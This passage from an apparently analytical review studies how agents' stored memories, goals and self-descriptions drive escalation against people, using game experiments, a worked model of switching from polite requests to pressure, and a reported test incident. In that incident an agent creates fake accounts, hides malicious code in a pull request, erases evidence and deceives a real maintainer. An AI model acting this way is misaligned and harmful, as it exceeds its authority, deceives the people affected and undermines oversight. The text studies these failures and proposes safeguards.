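Liu and colleagues repeated the games without asking the models to reason first. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 with 80 rounds of Trust Game history, which cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning devotes more of it to listing past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

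That example comes from a comparison that selected the worst game for each model. Across all 28 settings with 80 rounds of history, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7. Reasoning often made the problem worse, but the problem also occurred without it. Gemma's cooperation in the Public Goods Game was 53.0% with reasoning and zero without. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 96.8% with two rounds of history to 25.3% with 80.

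The content of the reasoning may matter more. Liu and colleagues collected 1,751 passages from the Public Goods Game about the future, such as long-term gains or encouraging others to cooperate, and trained Mistral 7B on them. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in games outside the training data, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

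This is weaker evidence about forgiveness than it looks. The researchers did not select passages by the move that followed, but 98% of passages with this style ended in cooperation, so Mistral could simply have learned to cooperate. It learned more than the cooperative option's name, because that name was different in the Traveler's Dilemma. But Liu and colleagues report no games between the retrained model and a partner that keeps defecting, so it is hard to tell whether the model forgives or just cooperates regardless of what its partner does.

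### Whether the models became more suspicious

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues associate the breakdown with a loss of forward-looking intent "rather than rising paranoia". Yet one of their figures shows a "paranoia ratio" that rises as histories get longer. The two statements are compatible, because the ratio is

$$\frac{P}{P + C}$$

where *P* is the frequency of defensive words such as "betray", "risk" and "exploit", and *C* is the frequency of cooperative words such as "trust", "mutual" and "long-term". The ratio can rise because *P* grows or because *C* shrinks.

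In GPT-OSS-20B, defensive words fell slightly between the shortest and longest of these histories, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand. Cooperative words fell much further, from 35.6 to 15.3, so the ratio rose from 0.29 to 0.49. Of the five models in this analysis, only Llama 4 Scout used more defensive words with a longer history, an increase of just 7%. Paranoia did not generally rise in absolute terms, as the abstract states, but suspicion took up a larger share of what the models wrote about their partners.

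The word lists are crude. "Defect" counts as paranoid, although it is the ordinary name of a move, and "optimal" counts as cooperative. Gemma's calm decision to keep defecting in round 256 contains no word from the paranoid list, so word counts may be unreliable warning signs.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, measured tone instead. Their agents moved around a two-dimensional space and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors. Longer memories suppressed cooperation, and the agents' reasoning about the past became more negative as memory grew. The change in tone could be the same loss of positive language that Liu and colleagues found, without any increase in hostility.

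### Unforgiving play in other models

An agent can be unforgiving even with a short history. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. The result held when they changed the wording, the labels and the story around the game.

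GPT-4 may have been exploiting its partner rather than punishing it. In this version of the game, defecting against a cooperative partner earned 10 points and cooperating earned 8. GPT-4 also defected throughout when the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect only once, so a failure to understand the partner doesn't explain its play. But when they added a sentence saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, at round 3 according to the earlier preprint by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023).

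Messages between players can provide similar context. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), moves sometimes misfired, and agents with a neutral persona retaliated harshly when they couldn't talk. After both players had defected, these agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them, because the messages helped them tell accidents from deliberate defections. Agents with a deceptive persona kept defecting with or without messages.

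The experiment most like reading a stored note used the board game Ludo. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave six models positions in the game and in some cases told them that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces. The board was the same either way, so the capture was irrelevant to the best move. Qwen-Plus changed its move 33% of the time and DeepSeek-Chat 20%, while the other four changed theirs at most 6% of the time. These figures count any change of move, so they show that a sentence about a past injury can affect some models' decisions much more than others', but not that the models took revenge.

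### Apologies between current models

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four more capable models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had gone. Each copy chose whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then made one more move.

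GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected against a cooperative partner, and then nearly always cooperated. The partner they had defected against was less likely to cooperate next, doing so in 66% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini. When Claude apologised for its own defection, its partner cooperated 76% of the time, compared with 46% when Claude did not apologise. Mistral often apologised after its partner had defected against it, then defected in about 80% of those cases.

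In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty points. After being exploited by a partner, GPT-5.5 defected next in 2 of 60 cases, Claude in 28, Gemini in 39 and Mistral in 59. Both players cooperated all eight times that Gemini compensated its partner, but the partner defected in 18 of the 22 cases where Gemini only apologised. With Claude, however, mutual cooperation was less common after compensation than after an apology alone.

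The agents chose for themselves whether to apologise or pay, so the apology or payment may not have caused these differences. Some defections may also have been mistakes, because Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing the option that meant defection.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also gave some agents one extra round of history. When Mistral apologised after being exploited, all 30 cases without the extra round ended in mutual defection, while 103 of the 480 cases with it ended in mutual cooperation. In almost all of those 103, the earlier round had been mutually cooperative. For this model, remembering a cooperative round before the exploitation sometimes helped to restore cooperation.

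### From a game to a maintainer

These experiments are most useful as evidence for the third step in the claim about stored refusals, that a record changes what the model does. Replacing the history changed the model's moves even though the game and the prompt length stayed the same, and the direction of the change depended on what the history contained. An agent that recalls the pull requests a maintainer accepted as well as the ones they refused might be more patient than one that recalls only last week's refusal. A retrieval system that ranks grievance notes above routine successes would remove that benefit.

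A maintainer's refusal differs from a defection in these games, though. A player who defects takes a larger payoff at the other's expense, while a maintainer who closes a pull request is usually deciding what is good for the project. A grievance note, unlike a bare record of the refusal, presents that decision as a betrayal, which could make an agent treat it as a move in a contest.

The agent's response would also differ. Defecting in a game means withdrawing cooperation, and the closest equivalent for a coding agent is to stop helping the project, perhaps by no longer testing its patches carefully or leaving altogether. None of the four games in *The Memory Curse* let a player publish an attack, threaten anyone, appeal to a third party or leave, so an agent facing a hostile partner could only cooperate or defect. The drop in cooperation shows that agents can become less generous, but it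 doesn't show the fourth step, a move to harder tactics.

In the games, each player's retaliation also prompted more retaliation from the other. A maintainer who closes a pull request and moves on gives the agent no new grievance to record. But if the maintainer responds to each complaint by restricting the agent further, the record could grow much as it did when two copies of the same model played each other.

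The choice of models also limits the conclusions. *The Memory Curse* tested small and medium-sized open-weight models, well behind the strongest available, and the more capable models in the apology study saw at most one earlier round. Results from one model are a poor guide to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's. No one has yet tested whether a history of 80 bad rounds would make today's strongest models less forgiving.

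Liu and colleagues also instructed every player to maximise its own points. Gemma's stated reason for refusing to cooperate in round 256 was that it would secure four points a round. Its explanation did not mention having been wronged.

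## Escalation from a stored goal, without a grievance

An agent outside a game can also put pressure on someone without holding a grievance. Suppose its files contain the line "Get the rainfall fix merged" and nothing about the maintainer's character. The maintainer closes the pull request, but the line stays in the files, so the agent looks for another way to get the fix merged. This is goal persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing a goal across sessions because the goal is stored and nothing marks it as closed.

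Escalation from a stored goal may look like a grudge to the maintainer, but a stored goal and a grudge would likely lead to different behaviour. An agent with only a stored goal would likely stop once another maintainer merges an equivalent fix. Until then, it would likely press anyone who can approve the change, even someone who has never rejected the agent's work. An agent acting on a stored grievance could keep criticising the first maintainer after the merge. The remedies also differ, because deleting every insult from the agent's memory leaves the unfinished task in place.

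### How a refused goal stays open

If a task list has only two states, open and done, a closed pull request leaves its task open. OpenClaw's default instruction to keep blocked objectives open has a similar effect. With a scheduled check every 30 minutes, the agent could read the same task 48 times a day without anyone mentioning the fix again.

Frequent checks also make silence look like refusal. If the agent counts each check without a reply as another "no", it will have counted five within two and a half hours of asking, possibly while the maintainer is asleep.

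Compaction can make matters worse by dropping the maintainer's conditions while the goal survives.

### When asking stops paying

An invented example shows how an agent could switch tactics without any hostility. Success is worth 10 to the agent, and each polite request costs it 0.5. After *n* refusals, it believes the next request will succeed with probability 1/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which suits someone who starts with no idea how likely success is and has seen only failures. The agent could instead apply public pressure, at a cost of 1 and with a believed success rate of 0.2. The expected gains are

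$$G_{\text{ask}} = \frac{10}{n+2} - 0.5, \qquad G_{\text{pressure}} = 10 \times 0.2 - 1 = 1$$

The agent takes whichever action has the higher expected gain and stops if both gains are negative. The last column of the table shows a second agent, which counts harm to the other person and therefore subtracts 3 for pressure. Pressure then has an expected gain of −1.

| Refusals so far | Believed chance that asking works | Gain from asking | Choice if pressure costs 1 | Choice if pressure costs 3 |
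|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.50 | Ask | Ask |
| 1 | 33% | 2.83 | Ask | Ask |
| 4 | 17% | 1.17 | Ask | Ask |
| 5 | 14% | 0.93 | Pressure | Ask |
| 18 | 5% | 0.00 | Pressure | Ask (break-even) |
| 19 | 4.8% | −0.02 | Pressure | Stop |

The first agent switches to pressure at the fifth refusal. The second never uses pressure and gives up at the nineteenth. An agent with no memory of refusals always behaves as if *n* were 0, so it keeps asking politely as long as something else, such as a scheduled job, keeps supplying the goal. An agent therefore needs to remember the count of refusals either to escalate or to stop, and the weight it gives to harm decides which it does.

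A small weight on harm only delays the switch. If the agent gives the harm from pressure a weight of 1.8, it turns to pressure at the thirteenth refusal. Pressure stops being worthwhile only when the weight is 2 or more. The value of the goal also matters. If success is worth 100, an agent that gives the harm a weight of 3 will still resort to pressure at the fourth refusal. Concern for the maintainer that is strong enough to prevent pressure over a minor bug fix may therefore be too weak to prevent it over a task that the agent's files describe as vital.

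An agent that plans ahead would wait longer before pressing, because it can still press if another request fails. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the chance that the next request works, and suppose it can ask once more and press once. Asking first and then pressing is worth 0.5 + 9*p*, while pressing first and then asking is worth 0.6 + 8*p*. Asking first is better as long as *p* is above 0.1, so this agent switches to pressing at the ninth refusal instead of the fifth.

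Nineteen polite requests would still be a nuisance to the maintainer. The penalty of 0.5 covers only the agent's own effort. If the second agent added 1.5 for the maintainer's time, it would stop at the fourth refusal.

The formula also treats each request as independent of earlier ones, which is wrong when the maintainer has a settled reason for refusing. An agent that understood "we reserve this issue for newcomers" should expect an identical second request to fail. But if it gave no weight to harm, asking again would be worth −0.5 and pressure would still be worth 1, so it would escalate after one refusal. Understanding a refusal better can therefore make an agent escalate sooner. MJ Rathbun also didn't ask again after Shambaugh turned it down for being an AI, although there is no evidence that it reasoned this way.

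### Thirty-four hours with one maintainer

In July 2026, an agent pursuing an unfinished task put sustained pressure on a real maintainer. The agent was Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

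In the most serious run, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended route to the flag. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent tried permitted methods and turned to GitHub only after they had failed. It found a project there and thought that a machine in the test network downloaded software from it. The project had nothing to do with the test, but the agent decided to get malicious code into it.

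The agent sent the maintainer a fake bug report and received no reply. It then opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code, having first studied the maintainer's past activity to estimate when they would be online. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), from a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, reports that the whole effort took 34 hours.

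A bystander inspected the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair." It rewrote its change history to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked the second. The agent also emailed the maintainer to urge approval, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and tried to put malicious code back in.

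The maintainer closed the pull request. The agent considered adopting yet another identity and, according to XenoSpectrum, continued until the run reached its token limit. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent was deceptive from its first message, so it did not escalate from a polite request to a threat. But it tried something new after each obstacle, such as a pull request when it got no reply and a second account after the warning. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes all this to the agent's effort to complete its task and describes the deception as a by-product. AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, but its standing instruction included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", along with advice to try different methods. For an agent with no clear limit on whom it may involve, that instruction works much like MJ Rathbun's "Don't stand down", though it doesn't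 mention bullies.

The test conditions also contributed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and it had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people. The misconfigured task can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

### What the agent's notes contained

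Stored notes played a part, though within one long run rather than across sessions. The scaffold periodically compacted the conversation into a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated such a summary by applying the same process to the transcript as it stood just before the agent opened its pull request.

The summary is long and businesslike. It describes the task and the maintainer's habits and accounts, and notes that GitHub had suspended two of the agent's accounts while a third still worked. It also includes a ranked list of next steps, which were to keep checking for a reply every few minutes and to open a pull request if none came. The agent had therefore planned its next tactic before the maintainer had said anything.

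The summary contains no complaint about the maintainer. It was made before the maintainer closed the pull request, so it can't show whether later summaries contained one. But the agent had already chosen to deceive the maintainer, who had not yet refused it anything. The summary's original wording called the real people "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In the worked example, that label removes the cost of harm, so an agent that would never pressure a real person at a cost of 3 could do so at a cost of 1 if it concluded that nobody real was involved.

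Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much the notes mattered by editing the summary and letting the model continue in a simulation. They replaced "personas" with "people" in every version, so the misleading label was not necessary for the behavior they observed. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that compromising the project would not lead to the flag. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs.

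Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect. The section told the agent to do nothing that might influence the two developers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The information about harm changed the model's answers but not its conduct, while an explicit prohibition changed its conduct most of the time. The effect of the prohibition supports the third step of the claim about stored memory, that a note can change what the model does, although here the note restrained it. The experiment doesn't show how much the stored goal drove the model to act, because none of the edits removed the task or the planned pull request. Even the versions with the prohibition still listed that pull request as a next step. Deleting only the plan would be a more direct test.

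The agent's goal stayed fixed, but its beliefs about the maintainer shifted. Järviniemi and colleagues took the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn. The longer an attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence does not explain the change. Another model reviewed the agent's observations and judged that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and that they supported a link in only one.

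Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning but have only indirect evidence. In the worked example, the agent's estimates respond to its failures, but an agent whose estimate of the harm falls as it invests more effort might never stop.

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. As with MJ Rathbun's blog, a public website served as memory between runs. A later agent could take over the means of pressuring someone without having been refused itself.

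### Which models stop, and why

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each run began with a summary of previous failed attempts. In one scenario, the summary listed 21 entries covering more than 19 hours of work that had gained no access. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and its reasons when it held back.

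| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
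| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. An agent that stops for that reason may resume when the difficulty goes away. In one run, Mythos 5 described a plan as "dead UNLESS a release appears organically". If an agent saved a sentence like that in a memory file, the goal would stay open until the right opportunity came along.

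More capable models can also get past more barriers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than either of the two earlier OpenAI models. Later Anthropic models did so much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

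These rates measure persistence after methods fail, which is not quite the same as after a person says no. Every run also started with a record of failure, so the evaluation can't show how much that record affected the rates. Running the same challenges with the failed attempts removed from the summary would show whether remembering them makes a model more likely to act against outsiders.

### Closing a goal after a refusal

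The simplest stopping rule is to mark a task as refused when the person entitled to decide says no. In the worked example, the agent would then stop at *n* = 1, long before pressure became attractive. The scaffold would have to apply the change everywhere the task appears, including scheduled jobs and any list of next steps in a summary. If a single line such as "if no response, try the other route" remained, a later session could resume the task from it.

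Closing the right goal is harder because a maintainer can refuse a pull request but has no authority to cancel the underlying goal, which the agent's user may still want to achieve. Mythos 5's pull request was only a means of finding the flag. If AISI's scaffold had closed the task "get this change approved" and left "find the flag" open, the agent could have created another task involving the same person. A useful rule would therefore cover the person and the project as well as the task, such as "Make no further attempts through this maintainer or this project, from any account."

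The experiment with the edited summary suggests that such a rule should be a direct prohibition rather than a description of the maintainer's wishes. Even the prohibition failed in 3 runs, which is too many for a rule meant to protect people. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and it is introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring. For an ordinary coding agent, the equivalent would be a setting that blocks it from creating accounts, emailing maintainers or posting about named people until its user approves.

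The rule also needs to take effect early, because a limit that applies only after several hostile messages may come too late. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the two investigations, models attacked less often if they recognised the harm at the outset, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

Someone also has to decide who can close a goal. If anyone could, a stranger could stop an agent's legitimate work with one comment. But a rule that only the maintainer's objections count would have allowed the agent in the Mythos 5 case to ignore the first public warning, which came from a bystander with no authority over the project. A sensible compromise is to let only the person in charge close the goal, but have the agent pause and ask its user whenever anyone gives a credible warning of harm.

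### When the refusal was a mistake

Closing a goal at the first refusal will sometimes throw away good work. A maintainer may misread a patch, or an automated system may close a pull request because nobody has commented for a month. Suppose one refusal in ten is a mistake and each contribution is worth 10 points, as in the worked example. An agent that gives up at every refusal then loses 1 point per refusal on average. If a person could review every refusal and catch every mistake, the review would be worthwhile as long as it took less than 1 point's worth of effort per refusal. Small bug fixes could easily take more, since the person has to read the code and the discussion to judge who is right.

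Passing the decision to a human also works only if the human actually decides. If the user tells the agent to decide for itself, as MJ Rathbun's operator usually did, the agent still has the same open goal and can treat the reply as permission to choose its own methods. A safer default would be to treat the goal as closed until the user explicitly reopens it, so that a vague or missing answer doesn't count as approval.

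A less restrictive rule would allow one more request if the agent has something new to offer. It could resubmit after fixing a failed test, or point out that the maintainer's objection concerned a different file. It could not repeat the same request or argue that the decision was unfair. This would correct many mistaken refusals while limiting the demands on the maintainer's time. However, the agent would decide what counts as new, and Mythos 5 presented its replacement code as a correction. A fixed limit of one further request would contain that problem, because it would apply no matter what the agent considered new.

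Circumstances may change, so the scaffold can store a condition along with the refusal, such as "reopen if the project changes its AI policy". The condition should depend on the maintainer's decision or the project's rules. If the agent instead records "blocked, no working account", it will have a reason to try again as soon as it gets one.

Wrongly continuing a task can also be harder to undo than wrongly dropping it. If an agent wrongly drops a bug fix, the code still exists and its user can revive the task with one message. An agent that wrongly continues may leave the maintainer to deal with a public accusation or a set of fake reviewers, and closing the task in the agent's files will not undo that.

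## Self-reflection and changing self-descriptions

A stored goal stays the same until someone changes or closes it, but an agent's methods can change from session to session. Many agents have a self-reflection loop, in which they write lessons about their own conduct and act on them later. The claim about stored refusals depends on such a loop in its fifth step, where recorded outcomes strengthen the pattern. An agent may save what it learns as a lesson about what to do or rewrite its identity file.

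### Act, judge, write, reload

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential version of the loop. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator judges the attempt using a test, a simple rule or another language model. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record of it and writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do instead. The program saves this explanation, resets the task and adds the explanation to the context for the next attempt. The agent keeps only its most recent explanations, usually one to three.

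In one experiment, the agent had to find and move objects in 134 simulated household tasks. The evaluator was a rule that triggered reflection if the agent got stuck repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. With reflection, the agent kept learning to solve more tasks over 12 rounds and completed 130. Without it, progress stopped between the sixth and seventh rounds.

Reflexion also helps newer models. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested it with three recent open-weight models on three sets of tasks. Reflexion did better than an agent without memory in all nine combinations, although one gain was only 0.3 percentage points. With Gemma 4 31B, success on household tasks rose from 72.7% to 98.0%.

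An OpenClaw agent that follows its default instruction to record lessons runs a looser version of this loop. It can carry a lesson from one project to another, and a maintainer's opinion of it doesn't reset after a bad attempt. The agent also usually has to judge for itself whether an attempt went well, and that judgement largely determines the lesson it records.

### What counts as success

Suppose an agent publishes a post attacking a maintainer who closed its pull request. The post gets 40,000 readers, the pull request stays closed, and two other projects block the agent. The agent could draw different lessons from these results, depending on how it measures success.

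| Measure of success | Verdict on the post | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and comments | Great success | Name a maintainer in the next post too |
| Pull requests merged | Failure | Try something else, which could be milder or harsher |
| Projects willing to accept its work | Serious failure | Don't publish complaints about maintainers |
| Planned actions completed | Success, because the post is online | Respond to refusals quickly and publicly |

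If an agent measures success by attention, an attack that draws attention teaches it to attack again. This can happen even if the agent doesn't dislike the maintainer. An operator could set this measure by asking for a popular blog, without thinking about maintainers. If the agent instead counts completed actions as successes, it can judge a tactic successful before anyone has reacted to it. MJ Rathbun saved "Fight back" as a lesson at that stage.

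Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, showed how a badly chosen measure can teach an agent the wrong lessons. They simulated a customer service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings customers gave them, and tested its safety every ten rounds over 100 rounds of conversation. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That single incident was apparently enough for it to start treating refunds as a way to get high ratings.

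That experiment was one run with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and only ten test questions at each check. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with an invented history of actions and feedback. In one, a medical agent's history favoured reassurance, so it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Across seven models, agents with these histories acted against the interests of users or others in an average of 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these rates measure how readily models follow a skewed record rather than how often agents build one.

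*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report that retested this problem, attributes it to agents saving episodes that earned good feedback. A tactic that worked under particular conditions can then become a general strategy. For an agent that has attacked a maintainer, those conditions might include a slow news day or a well-known maintainer.

### Agents that copy their past

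An agent may repeat what it did before even if it hasn't written down a lesson from it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieved records of similar past tasks before starting a new one. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled its earlier output, a pattern the researchers call "experience following".

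They then varied which finished tasks the agents saved. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right, mostly using GPT-4o-mini.

| What the agent saved | Health records agent | Driving agent | Network security agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
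| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, because they copied their own mistakes and then saved the copies. Strict selection worked best, but it required knowing the correct answer. A dispute with a maintainer has no correct answer to check against, so at best a language model would check the agent's record of it, less strictly.

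Experience following also suggests that an agent's first response to a refusal matters more than later ones. The second closed pull request will look much like the first, so a memory search will probably return the record of what the agent did then. The agent may then repeat that response, whether it was to apologise and ask what would be welcome or to write an angry post.

Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's memory may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a cycle in which a mistaken rule shapes an agent's actions, the agent records those actions, and it later reflects on the record and arrives at the same rule. For example, a user could delete "Fight back" from an agent's lessons but leave a daily note describing how it researched and criticised a maintainer, and the agent could relearn the lesson from that note. Wang and colleagues found that later lessons were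 associated with earlier ones in a way that fits this cycle, but the association doesn't prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

One proposed remedy is for the agent to store records of past attempts but not lessons drawn from them. Before each task, the agent looks up similar attempts and their outcomes. If past results suggest that advice will help, it writes advice for that task and discards it afterwards. This design had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. ExpeL, an older method that keeps general rules, cut Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 29.3% without memory to 7.2%, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%.

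For refusals, this would mean that the agent keeps the record "pull request closed, post published, still closed" and reconsiders what follows from it each time. But the agent would still see that it had responded with a post, so it could imitate that response.

### Harmless lessons with harmful effects

An agent can become less safe even if none of its lessons is hostile or wrong. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising useful strategies. With those strategies in its context, the share of requests for harmful code that it declined fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

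*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in seven models. The researchers had agents gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With stored experience, the share of harmful tasks carried out in one web-browsing test rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the shares were 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the content of the memories and not from the longer prompt.

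Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to carry out ordinary steps, and they contained almost nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. Safety fell early and did not recover, and it kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

A coding agent's memory is also likely to consist mainly of finished work. This might make the agent more inclined to act on a rejection than to leave it alone, even if its memory contains no grievance. But the agents in these studies were obeying harmful requests, not retaliating against anyone. The experiments are strong evidence that stored experience changes conduct, but only indirect evidence about how agents behave in disputes.

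### When the stored text describes a character

A self-description applies to everything the agent does, unlike a lesson, which usually applies to a particular kind of task. It is also harder to disprove. An agent can discover that a method for speeding up code doesn't work, but no result will prove that the agent isn't "someone who never backs down".

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly an identity file affects an agent's public behavior in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. One agent's identity file, SOUL.md, described an argumentative character called Contrarian. That agent used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for an agent with the default file and the same model.

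The difference is large, but the measure includes words such as "but" and "however", and each file had only one agent. Contrarian also asked the most questions and hedged more than any other personality tested, so it may have been a lively debater rather than hostile. Wilson and colleagues gave every agent a fixed identity file, so the experiment shows the effect of a combative description but not whether an agent would write one after being refused.

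### Whose impatience?

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest numbers on stored dispositions. The researchers tested whether memories about personality could change the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In one example, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memories mention that someone skims novels. The agent chooses a quick check of the data when it should choose a comprehensive one.

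The researchers wrote 105 scenarios of this kind, covering five traits: impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk and self-reliance. They ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed one trait. They measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across all eight models, this degradation rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories.

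The traits belonged to the user, not the agent. The memories described the user's private life, and the model wrongly applied them to the user's professional work. The study therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes impatient by recording its own impatience, let alone hostile by recording its own anger.

An agent could become combative without being refused anything. OpenClaw loads USER.md in every session, and that file might record that the user haggles over everything and never accepts a first "no". The agent could carry that attitude into a discussion with a maintainer. The self-reliance scenarios targeted settings that require someone's approval before an action. If an agent turned off such a setting because its user likes to manage alone, it would remove a check that could stop an attack on a maintainer.

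Dabas and colleagues also examined how the effect works inside one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The memories pushed its internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or thrifty. When the researchers pushed the activity the other way, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. So the model seems to have treated a description of a person as an order. The experiment did not include an identity file, but such a file is already close to an order, so its effect could be at least as strong.

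Memory software can make the confusion worse. In tests, three common memory systems often dropped the personal context of a preference and saved it as a general rule. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07.

These rates come from a deliberate worst case, in which a program rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Nobody knows how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios that shared a trait but no key words, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

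### Changing the description back

If an agent's self-description has become combative, the obvious repair is to restore the old one. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether this works. The experiment gave GPT-4.1 mini either a careful self-description or one that favoured quick, decisive answers. A second model then scored how decisive the answers were on five difficult workplace decisions.

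| Self-description | Stored memories | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Saved while the description was decisive | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Same memories kept | 5.4 |

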